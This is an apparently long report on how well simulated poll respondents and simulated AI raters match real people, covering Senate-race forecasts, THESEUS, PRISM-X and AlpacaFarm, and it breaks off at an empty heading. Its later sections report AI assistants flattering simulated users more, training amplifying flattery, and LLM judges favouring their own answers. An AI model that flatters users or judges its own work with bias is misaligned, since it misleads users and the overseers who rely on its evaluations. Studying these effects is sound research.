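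Simulations sometimes even misidentify the more popular side of a policy question. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports one such case, a question about whether to limit local zoning rules so that builders can put up more homes. The simulation put the less popular position ahead and exaggerated support for both. Verasight describes the question as out of sample, as a government's question would be if nobody had polled the policy before.

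## Opinion polls and the 2026 US Senate elections

Unlike most surveys, election polls can later be checked against counted votes. In November 2026, simulated polls of 14 US Senate races missed the margin between the two main parties by 8.3 percentage points, while averages of human polls from the same day missed it by 6.4. On other questions, researchers can only compare simulated answers with human surveys, and the gaps range from about 2 points for presidential approval to more than 10 for some less familiar subjects.

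### What synthetic pollsters offer

According to Verasight, only about 0.5% to 2% of Americans respond when a pollster calls or texts. This low response rate raises costs and casts doubt on how representative the respondents are. Gallup has begun researching simulated respondents, and other companies already sell them. Many of these products are digital twins, simulated respondents modelled on particular real people.

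One seller, StatSocial, bases its twins on the behaviour, interests and demographics of more than 150 million US adults. Its *How Accurate Are AI Surveys?* reports an average error of 3.3 points against published figures from Pew, Gallup and Nielsen, compared with 5 to 6 points for online panels that anyone can join. The company also promises results in under two hours. Its sales material, *Digital Twins Validation Benchmark Study 2*, advertises "probability-panel accuracy", but the same page says that probability panels, which recruit people at random, have an error of 1 to 3 points. A larger problem is that the model's training data may have included the published figures.

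YouGov (2026), which runs its own panel of survey respondents, argues that digital twins need a continuously updated record of real people. Such a record could help twins reflect recent changes in opinion, but the company has to keep surveying people to maintain it.

A team led from the London School of Economics and New York University also found that one synthetic platform's results closely matched those of human panels, as Lagonsin (2026) reported in *AI synthetic audience matches human polling in study*. The team compared the platform with seven online sampling services, using answers from 7,755 people in the UK. However, online panels have their own errors, and the study covered only one synthetic platform.

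The least favourable tests come from organisations with an interest in human surveys. Verasight sells them, and Prolific, whose study appears below, supplies researchers with human participants. Pew Research Center is a non-profit, but its reputation rests on interviewing people. Deane (2026) wrote in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* that the Center does not use AI to create or model public opinion.

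### Exaggerated differences and false unanimity

Pew published its own test of digital twins, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, in September 2026. Chapekis, Lau and colleagues (2026) gave AI models profiles of respondents, asked questions that included topical issues and factual knowledge, and compared the simulated results with high-quality polls and across models. The twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. They also exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal (see the chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*).

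Giving each simulated person the most likely answer for their group can produce both of those last two errors. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another support a policy, and the model's estimates of these figures are exact. Simulated support would still be 100% in the first group and 0% in the second, so a gap of 20 points would become 100. If 55% of both groups supported the policy, simulated support would be 100% in both.

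Verasight's January 2026 test contains clear examples. In *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, Morris and Leff describe inviting pollsters and market researchers to submit questions. They put the questions to 2,000 US adults and had GPT-5.2 answer for a simulated copy of each adult. The table uses the first three questions in Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, each asked of 1,000 people.

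| Answer | Real people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| A degree is "somewhat important" in the job market | 43% | 100% |
| Getting health care was "always" easy | 43% | 0% |
| Getting health care was "always" or "usually" easy, income under $50,000 | 73% | 0% |
| The same, income over $150,000 | 84% | 96% |
| "Rarely" unplugs from all devices, Democrats | 31% | 7% |
| "Rarely" unplugs from all devices, Republicans | 24% | 47% |

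The simulation showed a 96-point income gap in access to health care, when the real gap was 11 points. It also reversed the difference between the parties on unplugging from devices. An even split among the answers would have been closer to the real results on all three questions. On the question about degrees, the simulation's average error was 23 points, compared with the 10 points an even split would have produced.

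Across 52 single-answer questions, the simulated share for each answer was off by an average of 14.5 percentage points. Verasight left questions that allowed several answers out of its main analysis because the simulated results for them were so poor.

### Prolific's test of interviews and probabilities

Researchers at Prolific tested whether better personas or better prompts would solve the problem. They surveyed 996 Americans about politics and consumer topics and added interviews conducted by an AI. They then simulated the answers using increasing amounts of information about each person, up to full interview transcripts.

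Simulating individuals from demographics produced about three times the error of asking the model once for the overall distribution of answers, according to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*. Adding interview transcripts restored about half of the lost variation but was still worse than the single estimate. For a prior on a national percentage, asking the model once may therefore be cheaper and more accurate than simulating a thousand personas.

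Asking each persona for probabilities instead of one answer reduced the error by 35% to 48%. If that reduction applied to the demographic personas, their error would still be 1.6 to 2 times that of the single estimate. No method was as accurate as a second human sample.

The method that was worst at reproducing the spread of answers was among the best at identifying the most popular one. One would expect this from false unanimity, because turning a 55% majority into 100% doesn't change which answer is most popular. A company that tests only whether its simulation identifies the most popular answer could choose the method with the least realistic percentages.

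### Verasight's strongest simulated poll

In its fourth study, published in June 2026, Verasight tried to give the method its best chance after three studies it called "largely discouraging". In the first, it simulated 1,500 respondents with GPT-4o-mini. The error on approval of President Trump was about 4 points overall but about 15 points among Black and Hispanic respondents. In the second, the researchers added voting records and each person's opinion of tariffs, and used a newer model, GPT-5. These changes improved the estimate of how people would vote in the midterms but worsened the estimate of Trump's approval. The third study was the January comparison.

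The new system, called THESEUS, worked in five steps:

1. The researchers drew 1,000 adult citizens from the 2023 American Community Survey to get realistic combinations of age, race, education and income.
2. They added facts about each person's local area, such as its median income and its vote in 2020.
3. They fitted statistical models to about 15,000 human interviews and used them to assign each simulated person a party, an ideology, a 2024 vote, a view of their own finances and a news source.
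4. GPT-5.4 reasoned about each profile and gave a probability for every answer to 16 questions.
5. The researchers weighted the results to match the population, as they would in a human poll.

The table shows the average error for half of the questions, measured against Verasight's human surveys.

| Question | Average error, points |
|---|---|
| Party preference in the 2026 congressional election | 1.8 |
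| Trump's job approval | 2.1 |
| Easier immigration for highly skilled workers | 4.1 |
| New tariffs | 5.3 |
| Single-payer health care | 6.5 |
| Deporting all undocumented immigrants | 9.2 |
| Choosing between tax cuts, social spending and the deficit | 11.0 |
| Awareness of the US strike in Venezuela | 12.8 |

The average over all 16 questions was 6.6 points. A random sample of 1,000 people would miss a true share of 50% by about 1.3 points on average, so the first two results are close to what another human poll would achieve.

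The language model had little to infer on those two questions, because party, ideology and past vote account for more than 95% of the variation in people's answers, and the statistical models had already assigned these traits using real interviews. An ordinary regression on the same traits might have done as well. The 15,000 interviews would cost about $65,000 to $70,000 on Verasight's panel, so the system costs far more than the model calls alone.

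The researchers also told GPT-5.4 how often people tend to say "don't know", for example 18% to 35% of the time on unfamiliar policies, so any accuracy in its "don't know" shares partly reflects the researchers' own knowledge of surveys.

Errors within party groups were about twice as large as the overall error, averaging 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. They partly cancelled out in the national figures. THESEUS pulled both parties towards an even split, whereas Pew's twins exaggerated the differences between them. The use of probabilities may explain this, since a model that assigns middling probabilities to every persona produces groups that are too similar. A fixed correction that shrinks all simulated group differences would have made the THESEUS estimates worse.

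Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the overall error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. Combining GPT with Claude made almost no difference, which suggests that the two models share many errors.

Verasight attributes 3.6 points of the 6.6-point error to the statistical models in step 3, whose estimates of party and similar traits were off by that much, and the remaining 3.0 points to the language model. This subtraction assumes that the two errors always push the result in the same direction. If they were independent, the language model's error would be about 5.5 points, since 3.6² + 5.5² is roughly 6.6². More accurate estimates of traits would then improve the poll much less than Verasight's figures imply.

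### Why richer personas help less than expected

For the Columbia Business School study *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), researchers gave GPT-4.1 about 128,000 characters of information on each of 1,784 people and asked 164 new questions. The correlation between people and their digital twins was about 0.20, which shows how little a long profile can add. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA lists the results in *Цифрові двійники ШІ* (2026).

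| Information in the prompt | Accuracy, from 0 to 1 | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full profile | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | not given |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | not given |

Most of the improvement over random answers came from knowing how people in general answer each question. The full profile helped distinguish one person from another, but a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people, compared with 2% for demographics alone.

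The interview and survey material in Park and colleagues' study helped much more, raising accuracy about 12 points above that of demographic personas. The current version of that study uses Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model than GPT-4.1, and its questions were probably closer to what people had already discussed. A profile full of personality tests and financial decisions may contain little information about whether someone would share a false news story, which was one of the subjects in the Columbia study.

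Verasight points to another reason. A regression fitted to survey data estimates how strongly each fact predicts an answer. A language model has to infer this from text written for other purposes, so it may give a striking but unimportant detail too much weight. For instance, it might predict that a gun owner supports tariffs because articles often describe gun owners who do. Adding more facts creates more chances for such mistakes.

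A simulated poll can also get the average wrong even when the model ranks individuals perfectly by their support for a policy. If the model overestimates everyone's support by six points, the national figure will be six points too high.

Information closely related to the question can still help. In Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report for Market Research*, adding data on related behaviour roughly halved some errors in estimates about brands, though large gaps remained. In THESEUS, having the model reason step by step before answering reduced the average error more than any other change, from about 8.0 to 6.7 points.

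### Events the model has not read about

New events are hard to simulate because the model has no record of how people reacted. THESEUS did worst on the question asking how much people had heard about the US strike in Venezuela in January 2026. The question described the strike, but the model had no information about how much news coverage followed or how many people had paid attention.

Adding current news to each persona's prompt made most answers worse. Every persona received the same briefing, and GPT-5.4 used its estimate of national opinion to choose each one's answer. This made the personas more alike, although real people differ in what they read and whether they believe it.

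A correction applied afterwards worked better. The researchers asked a model to research each topic and estimate the national result directly, then moved the simulated average halfway towards that estimate. They did this with a logit shift, which adds the same amount δ to everyone's log-odds:

log[p′ / (1 − p′)] = log[p / (1 − p)] + δ

Suppose two personas support a policy with probabilities of 20% and 40%, which average 30%, and the direct estimate is 50%. The target is then 40%, and a δ of about 0.47 changes the two probabilities to 28.5% and 51.5%. The personas still differ, and no probability can go below 0% or above 100%. But the result then comes partly from a forecast of the total, not only from simulated individuals.

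### The forecasts for 14 Senate races

A test on questions with published answers cannot show whether a model predicted the answers or memorized them. To avoid this problem, Morris, Leff and Enns fixed their forecasts for Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* (2026) five weeks before the November election. They started with a table that divides the population into 21 million combinations of traits and adjusted it to match the 2024 election results and Pew's 2026 figures on party identification. They then drew 1,000 personas per state from the table, and GPT-6-sol, a frontier model from OpenAI, estimated the probability that each persona would vote for each candidate.

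The researchers compared the forecasts and that day's polling averages with preliminary results from 5 November. They measured accuracy by root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error, which gives large misses extra weight.

| | Simulated polls | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error on the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
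| Error after removing the average lean | 6.0 points | 5.1 points |
| Winners called correctly, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The third row follows from the first two, because the squared total error equals the squared lean plus the squared remainder. Much of the simulation's disadvantage came from its stronger Republican lean. The simulation was only slightly worse at predicting how the states would differ.

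Human polls did better in this election, but 14 races are too few to establish how much better they would do in general. The two methods differed by only one race in how many winners they called correctly. The 1.9-point difference in lean would be clearly distinguishable from chance only if the two methods' errors had a correlation of about 0.8 or more across states. The races also shared a national mood, so they are not 14 independent tests of a partisan lean. Human polls had a partisan lean nationally as well, generally understating the Democrats' advantage, according to *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (Keeter, 2026).

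Verasight also compared its simulated groups with the CNN Voter Poll. The simulation usually got the direction of differences between groups right, with a correlation of 0.79, but it made the differences too small, as THESEUS had done with the parties. The largest errors were for young voters, independents who leaned towards neither party, and people who had not voted in 2024. Party and past vote provide little information about many of these people.

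Another team's forecast erred in the opposite direction. In *Polling Without People*, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) simulated one week of polling for the House of Representatives elections. They gave their personas biographies, memories of important events and, in some cases, news. The model then followed the steps people are thought to take when answering a survey question, such as recalling what they know and forming a judgement.

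Compared with purely demographic personas, these additions moved the forecast towards the Democrats and in the direction of the polls, but too far. The forecast gave the Democrats a lead of 18.7 points, when the polling average was 8.7. Personas who received news favoured the Democrats more than those who did not, though the difference was very uncertain. Human polls generally understated the Democrats' lead, so the forecast may have been less than 10 points from the actual result.

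One simulation therefore leaned towards the Republicans and the other towards the Democrats in the same election year. An analyst cannot correct simulated polls by assuming that language models always favour one party, because the personas and prompts also affect the lean.

### Is a poll a measurement or a forecast?

The Senate test treats a poll as a forecast because it scores each method against the final result, but pollsters usually describe their work as measuring what people think now. *Frontiers in Making up People* (Recht, 2026) argues that the dispute over simulated respondents depends on this distinction. A measurement has to correspond to something that already exists, while a forecast only has to predict an outcome. Forecasters can predict an election without interviewing voters, using economic growth, the president's approval and whether the incumbent is running.

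Recht thinks language models are excellent at prediction and cites a new study by Eva Vivalt in which they predicted the results of randomized trials published in 2026 surprisingly well. But Recht sees no good reason to think digital twins simulate people accurately, and notes that the twins show almost no diversity within a demographic category.

Recht also criticizes human polls. Pollsters can't draw truly random samples, so they adjust the answers with models of who responds and who will vote. There is no agreed account of what a percentage of "public opinion" represents. Where Pew's simulated and human results differ, Recht asks which are right and whether an online panel should be the standard.

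Verasight is firmer, calling simulated samples "predictions, not measurements". It compares them to multilevel regression and poststratification, which uses a survey to estimate opinion in many small groups and then averages the estimates, weighting each group by its share of the population. Campaigns & Elections' *Synthetic Voters Aren’t Voters* (2026) similarly accepts that simulated voters may give useful predictions but treats them as fundamentally different from people.

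The strongest reason to distinguish simulated polls from human ones is that opinions can change unexpectedly. Suppose a scandal breaks on Monday and a tenth of a senator's supporters change their minds. A human poll on Tuesday can detect the change despite pollsters' adjustments, even if no analyst expected it. A simulated poll will give the same result as before unless someone adds the news to the prompt, in which case it will give the model's prediction of how people will react. In *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls* (Dimock, 2026), Pew's president lists synthetic surveys and fake respondents among the problems facing pollsters. A reader who mistakes a simulated poll for a human one may believe that someone has checked whether opinion changed.

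### A simulated poll used only as a prior

A prior is a forecast, so it doesn't have to be a measurement, but its weight should depend on how far off it usually is. By the rule given earlier, a simulation that is off by e should count as 0.25/e² people when opinion is about evenly split. At THESEUS's error rates, a simulated poll should count as about 770 people on party preference in the congressional election, 57 on an average question and 15 on awareness of the Venezuela strike.

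The prior is therefore most accurate where human polls are already plentiful. It is also not independent of those polls, because the model was probably trained on thousands of them. An analyst who combines a simulated approval rating with the latest polling average may count the same evidence twice.

In the Senate races, adding the simulation to the polling averages would probably have reduced their error very little. If the errors that remain after removing each method's lean had a correlation of 0.5, the best combination would give the simulation about a tenth of the weight and lower the error only from 6.40 to 6.37 points. If the correlation were above about 0.62, any weight on the simulation would increase the error, partly because the simulation would add to the Republican lean that the polls already had.

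The prior is more useful in a state with no polls. An error of 8.3 points on the margin is about 4.15 points on one party's share of the vote, so the simulation should count as about 145 randomly chosen voters. By the same calculation, the polling averages were equivalent to only about 240 voters. Polls usually interview far more people than that, but a larger sample does not remove a bias that the polls share, and it does not predict later changes of mind. An analyst could also make an estimate without personas by adding the expected national swing to the state's 2024 result, and the simulation should have to beat that estimate before it is used.

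The prior also makes analysts slower to detect changes. Suppose support for a senator falls from 50% to 40% after the scandal, and a poll of 500 people finds exactly 40%. If the simulation still says 50% and counts as 145 people, the combined estimate is 42.2%, so the analyst would report a fall of about 8 points instead of 10. With only 100 people in the poll, the estimate would be 45.9%, and the analyst would miss more than half of the fall.

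## Simulated raters and users in tests of AI systems

Companies use people's ratings of replies to train and test AI assistants. Simulated raters can supply such ratings quickly and at a fraction of the cost. In a large comparison published in May 2026, simulated people ranked four assistants in nearly the same order as real people did, but poorly predicted which assistant a particular person would like best.

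### Why developers simulate raters

Most preference data come from raters who read two replies to the same request and pick the better one. The developer can train a reward model to predict these choices, then adjust the assistant to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. To find out whether the training worked, the developer needs more ratings, because the earlier ones don't cover the adjusted assistant's replies.

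For *AlpacaFarm*, an early project on simulated ratings, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) paid crowdworkers $3,000 to compare 10,000 pairs of replies, and $242 for each test of a finished model. Simulated raters, all of them OpenAI models, cost as little as $6 per 1,000 pairs, one-fiftieth of the human price. They agreed with the majority of three people on 65% of pairs, about as often as another person did (66%). The rankings of the systems tested were also almost the same whether people or simulated raters judged them (rank correlation 0.98).

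Dubois and colleagues compared their simulated raters with a narrow group of 16 crowdworkers, chosen from 34 for agreeing with the researchers on more than 70% of test questions. Agreement with this group doesn't show whether a simulation can represent people with different tastes.

### What returning participants preferred

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested this with a much more varied group. In 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries had described how they wanted AI to behave and had rated replies from 21 language models. Two years later, 530 of them returned to compare four assistants based on Meta's open-weight model Llama:

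- the original model
- a pooled version, trained further on everyone's 2023 ratings
- an individual version, trained on the same ratings but with a short numerical code for each person, learned from that person's ratings
- a prompted version, which received a written description of the person with each request

Participants did not know which assistant was which. In each of four rounds, they sent one opening message to all four assistants and picked the best reply. They then chatted with the assistants for at least two minutes, and ranked and rated them. The rounds covered any topic they liked, their values, a controversial issue and their emotional wellbeing.

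| Assistant | Chosen for best opening reply | Rating out of 100, compared with original | Weekly price people would pay, compared with original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Original | 22.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Training on ratings clearly helped, but tailoring the model to each person added only about 1.5 points. Describing the person in the prompt made the assistant less popular than the original.

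Length explains much of this. The two trained versions' opening replies averaged about 355 characters, compared with 306 for the original and 262 for the prompted version. Each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57. When the researchers adjusted for length, the individual version still ranked significantly higher than the original, but the prompted version no longer ranked significantly lower.

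### Good at ranking assistants, poor at predicting people

Kirk and colleagues then had GPT-4o play each participant, using the person's demographics, values and description of how AI should behave. In one simulation, GPT-4o read the four transcripts of the person's real conversations and ranked the assistants. In the other, it held its own conversations with the four assistants before ranking them.

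The last column of the table compares each person's ranking with the order implied by the ratings the same person gave in that round.

| | GPT-4o, person's transcripts | GPT-4o, its own conversations | Person's own ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with human scores for the four assistants | 0.99 | 0.98 | not applicable |
| Same favourite as the person | 40.1% | 32.3% | 68.8% |
| Kendall's τ | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.57 |

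Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Four assistants make six pairs. A τ of 0.22 means the rankings agree on about 61% of pairs, and a τ of 0.57 means they agree on about 79%.

The correlations near 1 are weaker evidence than they seem, because they rest on only four assistants and a rater could recover most of the order by preferring longer replies, a bias that GPT-4o shared with people. The simulation that read transcripts also put the pooled version above the individual one. In a third simulation, GPT-4o started from the person's real opening message and put the prompted version above the original. A developer could have relied on these simulations to learn that training on ratings helps, but not to decide whether tailoring the model to individuals is worth the effort.

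Random guessing, which picks the favourite 25% of the time, is too weak a baseline for the individual results. In people's final rankings, the individual version was about 1.7 times as likely as the original to come first, the pooled version 1.6 times and the prompted version 0.8 times. Always guessing the individual version would therefore be right about a third of the time. GPT-4o did no better than this after holding its own conversations, even with a profile of each person. It beat this baseline when it read the person's transcripts, which may contain clues such as thanks or complaints.

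The order of the assistants in the prompt was part of the problem. After its own conversations, GPT-4o ranked the first assistant best in 44.9% of rounds and the last assistant best in 7.2%, although it was instructed to ignore order. People chose the assistant in each of the four positions 23% to 29% of the time. The researchers randomised the order, so this bias largely cancelled out in the overall scores, but it still distorted each ranking. Averaging over several orders, as the first bandit study did, would probably help.

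### Conversations between two models

The simulated users also favoured general policy debates such as universal basic income and remote work, while only real people brought up subjects such as abortion, Israel and Palestine, or recent news. Simulated users were much more alike than real people were, especially when discussing their emotional wellbeing.

The researchers had GPT-5.4 score users' messages from 1 to 10 on several traits.

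| Trait of the user's messages | Real people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery and easy agreement | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| Treating the assistant as a friend | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Volunteering personal information | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| Natural, informal writing | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Repeating details from the profile | 1.4 | 3.6 |

Because of these differences, the assistants flattered simulated users more than real ones, gave them more specific answers and expressed more opinions. Even a perfect rater would therefore have been judging different conversations from the ones real users had.

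In human conversations, a more flattering message from either side tended to precede a more flattering one from the other, but in simulated conversations, a more flattering message from the user tended to precede a less flattering reply. A developer who used simulated users to check whether flattery builds up over a long conversation could therefore miss it.

GPT-4o is now an old model, and Kirk and colleagues describe their prompts as a common but fairly basic method. However, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that more capable models were not reliably more realistic simulated users, except among OpenAI's models. In the study, 451 people completed 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight with an AI agent's help, and 31 language models played the same customers. On an index of similarity to human behaviour and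 feedback, the best model scored 76, while people scored 92.7 against one another.

Simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave all the necessary details at the start and rarely objected to mistakes, which made the agent succeed more often than it did with people. They also rated the service too highly. For GPT-5.1, the overall score was too high by 18% of the scale.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that tests with simulated users overestimated success rates on moderately difficult tasks but underestimated them on hard ones, so lowering every rate by the same amount would not correct the error. Using a different model to simulate the user changed the success rate by up to 9 percentage points. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

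Some safety questions, such as whether people trust an answer they have not checked, depend on users' decisions rather than their ratings. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) repeated, with language models in place of people, an experiment in which people saw the start of an AI's answer and decided whether to use it or look the answer up. People relied on answers that began confidently 83% to 90% of the time, depending on the subject, and on hesitant ones 6% to 15% of the time. One small model, Phi-3.5-mini, relied on hesitant answers 66% to 93% of the time, while another never relied on any answer. The most accurate of the open-weight models tested was still off by an average of 22.5 points.

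### Learning one rater's habits

A rater's past decisions may reveal more about them than a profile does. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked 32 trained raters to compare pairs of chatbot replies for helpfulness, harmlessness or both. For each task, a rater judged 100 pairs and could choose either reply or "neutral". The software recorded what they clicked and how long they spent on each part. The raters then watched replays of their sessions and explained their decisions aloud.

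The method predicts a new judgement in two steps:

1. The model sees up to eight of the rater's past judgements, some neutral and some not, and decides whether the rater would have a preference on the new pair.
2. If so, the model sees past judgements in which the rater did have a preference, and decides which reply the rater would choose.

The separate first step, which predicts whether a rater has a preference, makes neutrality an explicit option. This matters because raters chose "neutral" in 44% of harmlessness judgements and 31% of helpfulness judgements. But the second step, which predicts the direction of the preference, cannot correct a mistake in the first. If the model detects 75% of preferences and gets the direction right in 80% of those cases, it correctly predicts 60% of all preferences.

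He and colleagues tested the method with four language models and different numbers of examples. The table shows the percentage of judgements predicted correctly. Each row except the last two is an average over several settings.

| Information given to the model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No examples from the rater | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Past judgements | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Past judgements and interface records | 45.7% | 49.2% |
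| Past judgements and reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no examples | 48.2% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, eight judgements with reasons | 58.1% | 55.8% |

Reasons improved predictions the most, but they took about five times as long to collect as interface records. Interface records usually made predictions worse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gains of 9.9 and 5.8 points are probably a little too high, because the researchers picked this combination after seeing the results of all 64.

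The examples did contain information about the individual. Averaged over all settings, predictions based on a rater's own examples were better than those based on other raters' examples, by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 points on helpfulness. Compared with a rule that always predicts the rater's most common answer, the method did 1.9 points worse on harmlessness and 4.2 points better on helpfulness, but neither difference was statistically significant.

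The choice of examples may partly explain this result. The researchers balanced them between neutral and non-neutral judgements, so the examples don't show how often the rater is neutral, which is the kind of information the simple rule uses. A possible remedy is to ask the model for a probability and adjust it with Bayes' rule. Suppose a rater has a preference in only 20% of cases, and a model that saw balanced examples gives a 60% chance of a preference. Multiplying the model's odds of 1.5 to 1 by the rater's overall odds of 0.2/0.8 gives 0.375 to 1, a probability of 27%, so the prediction should be "neutral".

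He and colleagues also looked at cases in which a rater disagreed with the majority, about a fifth of the total. The method predicted these judgements correctly 36% to 37% of the time. A random guess would be right 33% of the time, and always predicting the majority's answer would never be right. The method was generally less accurate for raters who often disagreed with others, so it worked best for the raters whose views a developer could most easily have guessed without it.

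### Choosing between ways of asking

In 2023, Li and colleagues compared ways for an assistant to find out what its users want. GPT-4 asked some people open questions, asked others yes-or-no questions, and gave others examples to judge. Another group wrote down their preferences unaided. Each person spent up to five minutes on this, and GPT-4 then predicted their answers to new cases about which articles to read, which strings of text look like valid email addresses, or when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread.

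The researchers repeated the comparison with GPT-4 simulating the people. The methods that did well with simulated people also tended to do well with real ones for articles and email addresses, but not for moral judgements. Each subject had at most six methods to compare, so even the successful predictions are based on few data points.

The moral judgements may have been harder because their personas were less informative. A simulated reader had a short biography, and a simulated email user had an exact rule for valid addresses. A simulated moral reasoner might have only the statement that they followed a Kantian code of ethics, although few people apply a single moral theory to every case.

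People also don't always know their own preferences. One participant wrote that email addresses should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one that ended in .edu. A simulated person with a fixed rule is unlikely to make this mistake, so a simulation will underestimate the value of showing people concrete examples. A simulation also can't show how tiring a method is. Because simulated answers take no human time, Li and colleagues had to measure effort in the simulations by the number of questions.

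Gröner and Chiou (2026) found a sharper conflict in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, which tested whether an AI system could learn a user's style from edits. GPT-4o summarised a Wikipedia article, and the user edited the summary for a particular audience, such as children watching television. One version of the system showed GPT-4o the last five edits before it wrote the next summary, another kept a running list of the user's inferred preferences, and a third did not learn from the edits.

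When GPT-4o also played the user, both methods of learning from edits produced summaries that needed less editing after a single example, then stopped improving. With 30 real people, summaries based on recent edits did not improve significantly between the first and the last of ten articles. Summaries based on a list of preferences did improve significantly, but the researchers distrusted this result because all eight people in that group had edited mostly by deleting sentences. They concluded that learning from edits was not worth the extra computation, the opposite of what the simulation had suggested.

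The human result is inconclusive. Only 13 people tested the method based on recent edits, so a real benefit could easily have gone undetected. The researchers also excluded 16 people who had left the first summary unchanged, but kept anyone who left the last one unchanged. This makes the first summaries look worse than they were and could create an apparent improvement.

GPT-4o and people differed more clearly in how they edited. GPT-4o's edited summaries for children averaged 157 tokens (words or parts of words), while people's averaged 88. People often only cut a few sentences, whereas GPT-4o rewrote the text in a consistent, exaggerated style that another copy of GPT-4o could easily recognise and imitate.

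### When a model tests itself

In both of these studies, one model wrote the text or questions, simulated the user and interpreted the user's responses. A method can do well in such a test because the same model's assumptions shape both the simulated users and the predictions about them. For example, GPT-4 might simulate 90% of keen hikers as enjoying articles about politics, when the real figure is 50%. If it then predicts that every keen hiker enjoys them, it will be right about 90% of simulated hikers but only 50% of real ones. The persona library had the same advantage when its test users' answers came from its own personas.

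Similarly, a model that writes an ambiguous question will probably read it as intended when it plays the user, so the simulation won't reveal that people misunderstand the question.

A model that rates replies may favour its own writing or that of similar models. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model may prefer its own answers simply because they are better, which makes this bias hard to measure. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) deals with this by comparing the rank a model gives its own answer with the average rank other models give that answer. If the other models rank it 2.5 on average and the model that wrote it ranks it 1, that model's self-preference is 1.5. This measure can't detect a preference that all the models share but people do not.

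The evidence for self-preference is mixed. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found self-preference in every model tested on tasks with images, though it was relatively weak in GPT-4o. In most pairings of related Qwen models, the judge also favoured the other model's output. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the bias was stronger when a model recognised its own work. But in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models judged sets of story requirements, which carry no writing style, and self-preference disappeared when the authorship was hidden. Labelling a set as the model's own work raised its score, whoever had produced it. Hiding the author's name is therefore an easy precaution, but a reply's style may still reveal its author.

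The AlpacaFarm scores show how hard it is to identify why simulated raters and people differ. Simulated raters built on OpenAI models preferred ChatGPT's replies to those of an older reference model 61% of the time, while people did so 53% of the time. For GPT-4, the figures were 79% and 70%. Favouritism towards OpenAI's models could explain both gaps, but not why the same raters scored another OpenAI model, Davinci001, lower than people did (24% against 33%). The simulated raters may instead have been more decisive than people, since all three of their scores were further from 50%.

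### How a rating error reaches the assistant

Training can turn a slight bias in the ratings into a strong habit. Kirk and colleagues used direct preference optimization, which trains the assistant on pairs without a separate reward model. If raters prefer reply a to reply b with probability p, training to completion would change the odds of producing a instead of b as follows:

new odds = old odds × [p / (1 − p)]^(1/β)

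The constant β controls how closely the assistant stays to its original behaviour. Suppose people like a flattering reply and a plain one equally, but simulated raters choose the flattering one 60% of the time. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a flattering reply by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. An assistant that originally gave the flattering reply in 10% of cases would then give it in about 86%. Developers usually stop training before this point, so the real change would be smaller.

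Human ratings cause this problem too. On the 10-point scale, the two versions trained on people's ratings scored 0.5 points higher than the other two for flattery and 0.6 points higher for acting like a friend. Participants gave higher ratings to both traits. Simulated raters add errors of their own, and a developer who also uses them for the final test may not notice those errors.

Dubois and colleagues trained an assistant with simulated raters whose answers varied like people's, partly because the researchers had randomly reversed a quarter of them. After training, simulated raters preferred the assistant's replies to the reference model's 47% of the time, up from 37%. People preferred them 43% of the time, compared with 44% before, so the improvement appeared only in the simulation. People preferred the replies 50% of the time when the assistant was trained on more consistent ratings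 from a single GPT-4 prompt, and 55% when it was trained on human ratings.

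## Correcting simulated answers with a small human sample

Researchers found most of the errors described so far by comparing simulated answers with real ones. The same comparison can correct those errors. In prediction-powered inference, a researcher collects real answers from a small random sample of people, simulates answers for the same people, and uses the average difference to adjust a much larger set of simulated answers. This removes the simulation's bias however bad the model is. The gain in precision is usually small, because it depends on how well the model predicts differences between people's answers.

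### How the correction works

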